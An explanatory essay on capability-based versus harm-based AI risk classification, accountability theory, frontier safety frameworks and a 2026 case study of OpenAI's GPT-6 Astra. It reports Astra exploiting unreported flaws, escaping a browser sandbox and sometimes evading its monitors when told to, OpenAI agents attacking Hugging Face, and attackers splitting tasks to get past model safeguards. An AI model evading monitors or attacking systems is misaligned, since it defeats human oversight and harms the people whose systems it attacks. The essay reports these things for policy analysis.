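# Accountability critiques of capability-centred AI risk framing

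## Classifying AI risk by capability or by harm, and what accountability requires

Regulators and companies sort AI systems by risk to decide which systems need safeguards and who has to provide them. Under a *capability-centred* framing, assessors classify a system by what its underlying model can do, such as whether it can complete a cyberattack without human help. Under the competing *harm-centred* framing, they classify it by the harm people suffer and the uses that cause it, such as deciding who gets a job interview.

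Whether AI risk is classified by capability or by harm determines who is accountable, for what, and when. Duties based on test results, or on a proxy such as the amount of computation used in training, fall mainly on the company that trains the model, and can begin before anyone outside the company has used it. Duties based on use fall mainly on the organisation that applies the system to other people, and begin when it does so. Critics of classifying by capability say it draws attention away from those organisations and the people they affect, and towards unproven properties of models. Its defenders reply that classifying by harm leaves the makers of powerful models with no duties until somebody has been hurt.

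### Capability, hazard, harm and risk

A capability is something that testers can get a model to do. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe capabilities, in what they call crude terms, as a system's performance ceiling. A capability test therefore gives some idea of the most a model can do, which may be far from what it usually does in a particular office or hospital.

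An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, defines a harm as a negative effect that has already happened and a hazard as the probability of a future one. Under these definitions, a capability can contribute to a hazard but is never itself a harm. The hazard also depends on a person who would use the capability, a target, and any protections in between. The harms listed in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) include physical and psychological injury, damage to reputation, finances, property and the environment, and violations of human rights.

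The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and the severity of that harm. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) quote this definition in *Ethical Risk for AI* and add that a person can do wrong by imposing a risk even if no harm results. A reckless driver who happens to hit nobody, for example, is still accountable for driving recklessly.

Two roles recur throughout the debate. The *developer* is the organisation that trains a model, and it chooses the training data and objectives. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the model to use on or for other people, and it chooses the setting, the people on whom the system operates, and how much power the system has over them.

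### One hiring tool, two classifications

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a laboratory trains a general-purpose model, meaning one that can serve many tasks. A software firm adds instructions and an interface and sells the result as a product that scores job applications. A supermarket chain buys it, and its recruiters read only the highest-scoring applications. The laboratory is the developer. The software firm and the supermarket chain are both deployers, the firm because it puts the model to use for its customers.

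Suppose testers find that the model cannot break into a computer network unaided and gives no useful help to someone trying to make a weapon. Classified by capability, it is low risk and triggers no extra safeguards. The tests don't cover hiring, so the result would be the same whatever the supermarket used the model for.

The hiring tool is high risk when classified by harm. Douglas and colleagues note that the AI Act lists employment among its high-risk areas, along with biometrics, critical infrastructure, access to essential services, the administration of justice and law enforcement. An assessor who starts from harm would want to know whether the tool marks down people with career gaps, how many applicants it screens in a year, and whether a recruiter ever looks at the ones it rejects. The model's limited capability does not make the tool safe, and a weaker model may well misread more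 applications.

Conversely, a model that can break into networks unaided might sit on its developer's servers with no customers. It would rank near the top of any capability scale, but an assessor who starts from harm would have no use to classify and no injured person to consult.

In each pair of results, both assessors can be right, because one assesses a model and the other assesses a situation in which people use it. The dispute is over which finding should create duties, and for whom, and the answer depends on what it takes to hold someone accountable.

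### The parts of accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an *actor* and a *forum*, which is narrower than the common, loose use of the word to mean good behaviour. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but much of the later work on algorithms has borrowed his definition. He lists seven elements, which reduce to five parts. The right-hand column applies them to the hiring tool.

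| Part | What Bovens requires | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A person or organisation with conduct to explain | The laboratory, the software firm or the supermarket chain |
| Forum | A specific person or body to which the actor answers | A court, a labour inspectorate, a newspaper |
| Duty to explain | The actor must explain and justify its conduct, under a formal or an informal obligation | The chain gives its reasons for screening by score and describes the checks it made |
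| Questions and judgement | The forum can question the account and pass judgement on it | An inspector demands the scores and finds the screening unfair |
| Consequences | The actor may face consequences, formal or informal | A fine, an order to stop, bad publicity |

The last part most clearly distinguishes accountability from related concepts. Bovens holds that consequences must be possible, though the forum need not impose any. Without that possibility, an actor is only providing information. A company that publishes its test results is therefore being transparent, which helps a forum question it, but it has not yet been held to account. Consultation is not enough either. If the supermarket asks a trade union to comment on the tool before launch, the union has a say in the design, but nobody has to justify anything to it.

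Accountability in Bovens's sense is retrospective, because actors account for their conduct after the fact. But he accepts that it affects future conduct too, since actors who expect a hostile judgement adjust their plans. He also mentions parliamentary committees that oblige ministers to defend a position before they travel to a European council meeting. A forum can therefore ask for reasons before a decision has had any effects, provided the forum exists and the actor is obliged to answer it.

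His scheme also allows for obligations that actors impose on themselves, such as voluntary audits. So a frontier safety framework, in which a developer states the capability levels at which it will add safeguards, could supply the duty to explain. It would not necessarily provide a forum or consequences.

Douglas and colleagues define accountability as the responsibility to explain why something happened, and liability as the duty to compensate those affected. The supermarket could compensate a rejected applicant without explaining the decision, or explain it fully without owing compensation.

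Bovens leaves open who should sit in the forum. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) address this by combining his scheme with moral philosophy. They argue that people whose faulty actions contributed to a harm are candidates for the role of actor, while those who suffered it, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. This gives affected communities, the people who bear a system's effects whether or not they use it, a right to ask questions and get answers.

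### Four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who co-wrote that paper, had warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability. She identified four barriers to it, and the 2022 paper revisits each for machine learning.

The problem of "many hands" arises because large systems have many makers, and the person whose action came last before an injury is often not the one who made the decision that mattered. Machine learning involves even more people. One group picks the data, another trains and compares models, and another monitors the chosen model in use. Large companies also release general-purpose models that smaller firms adapt to a single purpose. Cooper and colleagues argue that if the maker of the original model was vague about what it was fit for, some of the blame may belong to that maker. The three companies behind the hiring tool could each blame the other two. Even so,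 Cooper and colleagues treat tracing such harms as a technical problem that people can solve.

*Bugs.* In Nissenbaum's account, software makers had taught the public to regard errors as a kind of natural hazard. The excuse is more plausible now, because a statistical system is certain to get some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an accuracy of 94 per cent. Its developers can excuse any missed tumour as one of the errors they expected. If the accuracy drops once doctors start using the detector, the developers can call that a bug too, rather than negligence.

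*The computer as scapegoat.* Nissenbaum wrote that blaming a computer is like blaming the bullet in a shooting. Today the scapegoat can be a margin of error. As long as the detector stays within that margin, its makers can treat it as a fact of nature, although people decided that 6 per cent was acceptable. Medsker and Virmani (2026) describe a cruder attempt to shift blame in *The accountability vacuum*. Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger, Jake Moffatt, about bereavement fares, and in 2024 the airline argued before a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal disagreed and awarded Moffatt C$812.

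Companies claim strong property rights in their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does, often in terms of service that few customers read. Cooper and colleagues also point to vendors who cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out, and manufacturers who accuse users of misuse. For harms that many parties helped cause, they propose strict liability, which lets victims recover damages without proving that anyone was at fault. This moves the cost from the victim to whoever was best placed to prevent the harm.

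Medsker and Virmani argue that Moffatt got his money because his loss was discrete, he was plainly the victim, the chain of causes was simple, and a competent tribunal was there to hear him. An applicant whom the hiring tool ranked three-hundredth would not meet most of those conditions. She may never learn that software scored her. She lost a chance, which is hard to price, and three companies contributed to that loss.

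### The charge against capability framing

Critics of capability-centred framing argue that it builds the barriers higher. In full, their case runs as follows.

1. **Properties of the model trigger the duties.** Extra safeguards apply when a test shows that a model has reached a set level of ability. The hiring tool never reaches it, so the people it rejects are outside the scheme from the start.
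2. **Developers then judge themselves.** They hold the model, they know the tests, and they decide how much remaining risk is tolerable. In Bovens's terms the actor is sitting in the forum's chair. The Knight essay draws here on older research into corporate self-regulation, which found that firms lack the independence that monitoring needs.
3. **Attention and money follow.** Staff, tools and research funds go where the duties are. Government testing institutes, in the essay's account, have come to lean on evaluation methods that industry developed.
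4. **The people who know the harms lose standing.** Where a field draws its boundaries affects who counts as an expert and who gets invited into political discussion, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out. If the question is what a model can do, then an employment lawyer or a rejected applicant has little to say about it.
5. **The properties are unproven.** All of this rests on forecasts. Somebody posits a hazard and then works out a path from it to an injury, which the Knight essay considers the wrong way round. Nor is the measured ability fixed. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026), a position paper with no quarrel with capability as such, describes three ways in which it can grow while the base model stays the same: more computation at the moment of use, added tools, and access to restricted assets. Institutions have then loosened their hold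 on known injuries in return for predictions they cannot check.

The essay's complaint about self-assessment extends to deployers. Its recommendation is that outside experts should take part whoever the regulated company is.

### The charge against harm framing

Those who want duties on developers have a shorter argument, and it turns on time.

1. **Use or injury triggers the duties.** This is the programme behind the slogan "regulate use, not development". The supermarket owes something to applicants from the day it starts to screen them. The laboratory owes nothing for having trained the model.
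2. **Before that, nobody owes a duty to anyone.** In the period before deployment a developer trains the model, tests it and uses it inside the company. There is no deployer yet, and no complainant with whom a forum could begin. Competition makes matters worse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey study of 272 experts, describes a collective-action problem: a developer that slows down to restrict dangerous abilities, or to protect its model from theft, bears the cost alone, while the benefit goes to everyone.
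3. **Some damage is beyond repair.** Compensation needs a survivor and a defendant who can pay. No court can call back every copy of a stolen model or reverse a mass poisoning. And since one model can serve for cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons work alike, a safeguard at the source may cover many dangers that regulators would otherwise have to catch one deployer at a time.

Scholars of fairness, accountability and law criticise capability framing, as do researchers who take a *sociotechnical* view, which treats the model, its users and the institutions around them as one system. Researchers who worry about catastrophic misuse, or about AI systems that escape human control, tend to criticise harm framing, with support from advocates of rules at the training and release stages.

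The camps overlap. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want work on bias and work on catastrophe in a single field, with each project judged on its merits. Medsker and Virmani give separate duties to developers and deployers. Although critical, the Knight essay acknowledges that developers' expertise is necessary and that some changes to models prevent harm, and it cites research on removing a model's ability to produce child sexual abuse material. The 272 experts assigned primary accountability for most risks to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

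## How capability thresholds create duties, and who enforces them

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer promises, or a regulator requires, extra safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) count twelve AI companies that published frontier safety frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit. OpenAI introduced its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. In 2026 OpenAI applied the framework's highest level to a model for the first time, so the whole procedure can now be traced in a real case.

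### From choosing a capability to publishing a result

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) identify three decision-makers in the April 2025 text, all inside the company: "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee; the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal leaders; and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

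OpenAI first chooses which capabilities to track. The 2025 list covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. To qualify, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The supermarket's hiring tool could misjudge applicants for years without causing harm close to that scale.

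OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list at this step, although it had tracked it under the first version and rated its o1 model Medium for it. Harm from persuasion tends to build up over many conversations and is hard to separate from other influences on a person, so it fits poorly with criteria that favour measurable and sudden harms. Coggins and colleagues object that a capability can enable severe harm without being measurable, new or irremediable, and they cite press reports alleging that persuasive chatbots had already contributed to deaths. None of the three decision-makers represents the people persuasive chatbots affect.

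Next come the tests and the levels that count as a pass. OpenAI combines automated evaluations, which it can run on every new model, with occasional deeper studies. The chief executive or a delegate provides the resources for this work and appoints the advisory group's members and chair. The framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

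- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

The definition gives no number for "many", so applying it takes judgement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that models with High capability need sufficient safeguards before release, and that models with Critical capability also need them during development.

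The advisory group reads a report on the test results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It then reviews the safeguards and can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections, though its advice should be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The newsletter ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged the 2025 text clearer than its predecessor but "underspecified". It complained that OpenAI had mostly not said how confident the company must be that a safeguard works.

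Some developers plan to present such evidence as a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace build these arguments from the first design through to decommissioning. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find that work on frontier AI mostly starts at release instead, and treats a model as safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it at that point. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it passed its test flights.

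The chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release the model, and can reject the advisory group's advice or decide without the group. The board committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision. In Bovens's terms, this is a forum that can impose consequences, but it belongs to the same company as the actor. The company publishes its findings and decision last, so the model may already be on sale by the time outsiders learn of them and can object through the press or their legislators.

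OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safety reviews between the stages of a model's development. The advisory group "may" review the resulting determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, an unreleased model. It had already rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The announcement was based on internal evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and extended monitoring to every application in which Astra acted as an agent. It also promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations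 on further tests.

On 18 August, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It attributed the slowdown to both Astra's possible Critical rating and an attack by OpenAI's own agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Its later account places the two-week pause after the attack, so the slowdown was at least partly a response to an incident that had already harmed another company, rather than to the threshold alone.

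The threshold's effect is clearer in the monitoring rules. OpenAI already required monitoring of training and evaluation runs in which its strongest models used tools. From 7 August it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools for any purpose. The company estimated that monitoring increased the computation needed for the monitored work by about 20 per cent. The broader requirement began when OpenAI suspected that Astra had the ability, which may have been after Astra acquired it.

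OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), which described the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws published more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these and, in the process, found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led sessions, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

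These examples involve a browser and an operating system. OpenAI itself decided whether they amount to "many" critical systems, and it chose the answer that was less convenient for it in the short term.

In the same announcement, the company concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers, including automated classifiers and monitoring, were meant to catch some of the rest. Only a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions at first, and defenders would get access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might slow or stop ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including tasks unrelated to security.

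OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning and two days after the Critical designation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI's accounts of those four weeks mention outside testers, but no outside body with the power to block the release. The company had chosen the capability, written the threshold, built the second test, set the safeguards and judged them sufficient.

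### Pledges that depend on rivals

A company that writes its own threshold can also rewrite it. OpenAI's 2025 text already lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability. Coggins and colleagues quote the conditions for doing this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. It must first confirm that the rival has released such a system, conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

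Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect without its earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a serious argument for letting a company relax its pledge when competitors don't hold back, and it starts from the collective-action problem described in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. If the others carry on, one company's pause may do little more than hand the lead to a less careful rival. But a pledge with this exception no longer binds the company when the pressure to break it is strongest. Stelling and colleagues also warn that when several developers measure their risk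 against each other, standards can fall across the industry without any one company appearing to lower its own.

Anthropic still chose to slow down after dropping the pledge. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Without the pledge, however, nobody could have held Anthropic to that delay in advance, and nobody can say which test result would make it delay again.

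### Two audits of the promises

In September 2025, Coggins and colleagues analysed OpenAI's framework to separate what OpenAI guarantees from what it leaves open. They used affordance theory, which studies how strongly an object pushes people towards an action. In their vocabulary, an object "requests" an action if people can get around it, and "demands" one if they can't. A car that chimes when the driver's seat belt is unfastened requests that the driver fasten it, while a car that won't start until the belt is fastened demands it.

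They compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories. They found that the framework requests some evaluation in three categories and research in three more. For the other 18, which include unfair discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud, it only allows evaluation. They found no category in which it demands evaluation. They also stress that the chief executive can bypass the advisory group, and that the board's power to intervene is a request too, because nothing forces the board to use it.

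The finding about guarantees is sound, but the standard is demanding. One of their reasons is that the framework is materially only a PDF file, which is true of any policy a company writes for itself, so their method would probably lead to the same finding for a much stricter voluntary document. Their claim that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with Medium capability for severe harm is weaker. They base it on OpenAI removing the Medium label because the label had played no practical part, which is far from encouraging release. They also analysed the framework's text, not the company's conduct. They acknowledge that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, hallucination and other problems outside the framework, and in August 2026 the company carried out the evaluations its framework requests.

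The second audit, by Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, appeared in December 2025 and covered all twelve companies. The auditors scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

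| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company copied the best peer on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies need no new science. Other industries have long known how to appoint a risk officer or run an internal audit. Yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to put off important decisions, including whether to pause development. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would tolerate, and most scored near zero on plans to look for dangers they had not already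 listed.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as tools for "internal iteration" on risk management than for external accountability. An outsider cannot easily predict what a company will do, or check afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

The percentages have limitations. The auditors took their template from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the audit, so a company that disagreed with the template would lose marks for it. They acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, that they checked whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, and that written commitments may differ from practice. Anthropic's score also predates its February 2026 rewrite. The pattern in governance is more robust than any single score because there is little room for interpretation about whether a company has described an internal audit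 in writing.

### The incentive not to look

Both audits treat weak promises as the problem. Stronger ones could create a different problem, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan consider laws that would apply to a developer once its model shows a dangerous property, such as a settled tendency to deceive. Their argument against such laws goes as follows:

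1. The duties would be costly and would begin only when somebody established that a model had the property.
2. For now, the people best placed to establish it are the developer's own staff. The relevant abilities tend to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure and nobody else has the model.
3. So a developer that investigates thoroughly risks bringing the law down on itself, while one that investigates less may stay outside it.
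4. The public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these dangers. A law with this trigger would therefore weaken the source of information it relies on.

This can happen without anyone lying, because a company can give its testers less time, test later, or stop at an ambiguous result. In August, OpenAI could have used its doubts about its perfect score on ExploitBench as an excuse to stop testing, but it built another test instead.

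Astra therefore shows that developers don't always avoid finding things out, but it is limited evidence on the argument itself, which concerns statutes. OpenAI was applying its own rules and chose the consequences. It also had a commercial reason to find out how good Astra was at hacking, because it sells security tools to defenders and a finding of exceptional skill is partly an advertisement. A developer would have a less obvious commercial reason to find out that its model is exceptionally good at deepening a lonely user's dependence.

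Feakins and colleagues' criticism of safety cases suggests that the problem is worse. If a developer can justify a release by showing that it found nothing wrong, a less thorough search makes the release easier to justify.

OpenAI's conduct on 7 August points to a partial remedy. It imposed safeguards because it *could not rule out* that Astra had reached the Critical level, weeks before it concluded that Astra had. If a developer has to assume that a model has crossed a threshold until good tests show otherwise, it has a reason to test, because skipping the tests leaves the safeguards in place. The weakness is that somebody must first decide that a model is capable enough to warrant this assumption, and at OpenAI the company made that decision itself.

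Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to base a developer's duties on its size and spending, so that test results cannot affect whether the law applies to it. A threshold based on training compute would also apply whatever the tests found, but the two expect companies to game that threshold too, by keeping models just below it.

### What a published threshold makes possible

The best defence of capability thresholds is that they create new public commitments and evidence, and that a law can later enforce them. When OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, by its own account no model was close to the levels it described. Because the company had published its definition of Critical, readers could argue in September 2026 about whether the browser attack and the two unreported flaws met it. Both audits depended on such documents. Without them, Stelling and colleagues could not have scored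 the twelve companies, and nobody could have shown that Anthropic's position changed in February.

Stelling and colleagues point out that once one company commits to a measure in writing, its rivals have trouble claiming that the measure is impractical or premature.

Companies' promises are starting to become legally enforceable. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the framework that the developer itself published, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Vague wording therefore protects a company from the state as well as from its critics. Punishing broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less, and the remedy is a legal minimum that they cannot set themselves. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian law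 and the European Union's code of practice. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and said that this includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements, so those practices remain voluntary.

OpenAI is also rewriting the older document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that models were approaching or reaching the critical levels the company had previously treated as hypothetical.

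By late 2026, some of the people who wrote the voluntary rules wanted compulsory ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation on frontier AI. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), these include risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and safety thresholds it must meet before continuing. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block any it considered unsafe. Under such a law, a developer would have to answer to an outside forum before release. OpenAI's accounts of the Astra decision do not mention such a forum. Critics thought the plan too weak, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

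In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, 30 November, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI called for safety standards that all the leading laboratories would share, but did not name a body to enforce them.

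## Whether safety can be judged from the model alone

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can properly ask a safety question without specifying the setting in which people will use the model. They reject the assumption in frontier safety frameworks that testers can judge how safe a model is by examining it. If they are right, a developer can't use its test results to show that it has nothing to answer for.

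### The phishing email

In phishing, a fraudster sends an email that lures the recipient to a harmful web page or attachment. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails, tailored to one person from public information. A typical email mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to click on a link. Nothing in that text is malicious, and a real colleague might send the same words. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which might collect the victim's password. The attacker needs the model only for the email, so the page is never part of the model's input.

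When a phisher asks a model to write an email, the model has no information that distinguishes the fraud from a marketing campaign. A developer could stop it writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails at all. Jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into breaking its rules, is a different problem, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers might fix it. The phisher's request breaks none of the model's rules, so a model that followed them perfectly would still write the email.

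*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) identifies two problems with giving a model more context so that it can judge whether a request is safe. To judge users' intentions, the model would need extensive access to their personal information, which could then be stolen. An attacker can also divide the work into harmless-looking tasks, such as scanning social media profiles, choosing targets and drafting messages, so that only the attacker's own code shows how the tasks fit together.

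Their 2024 essay applies the same reasoning to biology and disinformation. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask a model are about synthetic biology in general. People running a disinformation campaign can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context separately. The essay cites research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

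### Exceptions and limits

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for material that is a problem whatever anyone does with it, such as child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They also listed sexual images made without the subject's consent, until a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the subject consented. They withdrew the example, but noted that many developers sensibly make their models refuse to generate any nudes, because users lose far less from that than they would if models refused to write emails.

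The correction weakens the general claim more than its place in a footnote suggests. A safeguard inside the model can work without information about context if few honest users want what it refuses. Emails are the hardest case because nearly everyone wants them. A ban on detailed help with a few dangerous laboratory procedures would inconvenience far fewer people. Cybersecurity is between the two, since defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. Axios reported that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate work.

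The essay is mainly about misuse, including non-malicious misuse such as students cheating on homework. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument also applies to many cases of bias, accidents and other failures, "though less strongly", but they don't analyse those cases. They accept that studying models makes sense where people rely on flawed answers, and cite an investigation that found most models often answered election questions incorrectly.

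The supermarket's hiring tool from the opening example therefore falls largely outside their argument. Testers could learn something useful by giving the model matched applications that differ only in a career gap, but they would still need to visit the supermarket to find out whether a recruiter ever reads the low-scoring applications.

### Defences outside the model, and marginal risk

The two authors want most defences against misuse placed where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses already catch phishing, whether a person or a model wrote the message. For biological weapons, they would put the checks on orders for the materials.

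They also argue that, because any model can be misused, assessors should stop asking whether misuse is possible and instead estimate the model's *marginal risk*, meaning the risk its release adds beyond that of existing models and other tools, given existing defences. Using a framework they developed with a larger group, they judged the marginal risk of openly available models to be low for automated detection of software flaws and substantial for non-consensual intimate images.

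Such a comparison goes out of date when either the models or the existing tools change. The judgement about software flaws dates from early 2024, but in 2026 OpenAI's testers watched Astra find and exploit two unreported flaws. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. Each released model also becomes one of the existing tools against which assessors compare the next, so each release could add little danger while the total grows a lot.

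The result of a safety assessment also depends on which part of an attack the assessors measure. OpenAI tested whether a language model gave people better access to information about biological threats than the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was an improvement on studies that made no comparison with the internet. But an attacker also needs a laboratory and reagents, and the study did not test whether AI helps anyone get them.

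Judging marginal risk still requires capability tests, since an assessor can't say what a model adds without finding out what attackers can do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor want *red teaming*, in which testers play the attacker, to give defenders early warning of new kinds of attack, and they want outsiders to lead it. Developers have a reason not to test for dangerous capabilities, even without the kind of law that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise. A developer that discovered its model could run a whole hacking operation might have no way to prevent that use, and would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a tool for attackers.

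*Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) proposes a rule for governments based on marginal risk. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal, favours *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. If the evidence were unclear, the release would go ahead. OpenAI instead added safeguards when it was unsure about Astra, although restricting work on a model is a milder step than a government ban.

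### Who pays for misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor think the belief that safety is a property of the model has lasted because it suits everyone, companies included. If it were true, a company could check a model's safety before release and would be liable when its safety guarantee failed, "but not otherwise". A phishing victim would have no claim against the developer, because the model did what the developer had promised.

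They still hold developers morally responsible, although their view might seem to excuse developers even more thoroughly, since nobody can blame a company for failing to do the impossible. Defences outside the model impose large costs on the rest of society, and they argue that developers should bear some of those costs because developers profit from the beneficial uses. They add that legally "we have no tool to enforce that", and they call closing this gap the great challenge of AI policy.

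Some critics would start by requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, whatever the model's test scores. An analyst who can review hundreds of queries from one account has far more evidence than a model judging a single request.

Ball and Ramakrishnan note that American tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful injury, already requires developers to take reasonable care, so the claim that the law has no tool is too broad. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, concludes that developers probably owe their customers a professional's duty of care. It also describes a likely defence, that a user who jailbreaks a model breaks the chain of causation between developer and victim. The paper would allow this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, so that developers can't benefit from weak safeguards.

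None of this helps much with the phishing email. The attacker didn't jailbreak anything, the victim may never have been the developer's customer, and a developer that took reasonable care has not been negligent. The law therefore has no obvious way to make a careful developer share the routine costs of misuse.

In the 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against restricting what companies may release, partly because the burden would fall on firms "not directly responsible" for the harm. They prefer *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them, and see an advantage in its imposing no costs on AI companies. Their 2024 and 2026 positions are compatible, because a state could leave releases unrestricted and still charge developers for part of a hospital's extra security. But in the later essay they look to government for legislation and funding, and do not propose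 such a charge.

### Replies to the argument

Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, replied within two months in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He thinks it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system or the setting of use. He argues that choosing between them takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor said from the start that red teaming and model training were useful, and by 2025 they credited such training with reducing biased outputs and hindering casual attackers. The remaining dispute is over how much serious danger a safeguard inside the model can prevent. That depends on how many honest users the safeguard would block and whether an attacker could switch to a model without it.

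The two sides also differ over how widely to share attack tools. Narayanan and Kapoor report that security experts have generally concluded that it is better for everyone to have such tools than for only attackers to have them. O'Keefe argued in a later post that widespread access can increase risk even when a technology favours defenders.

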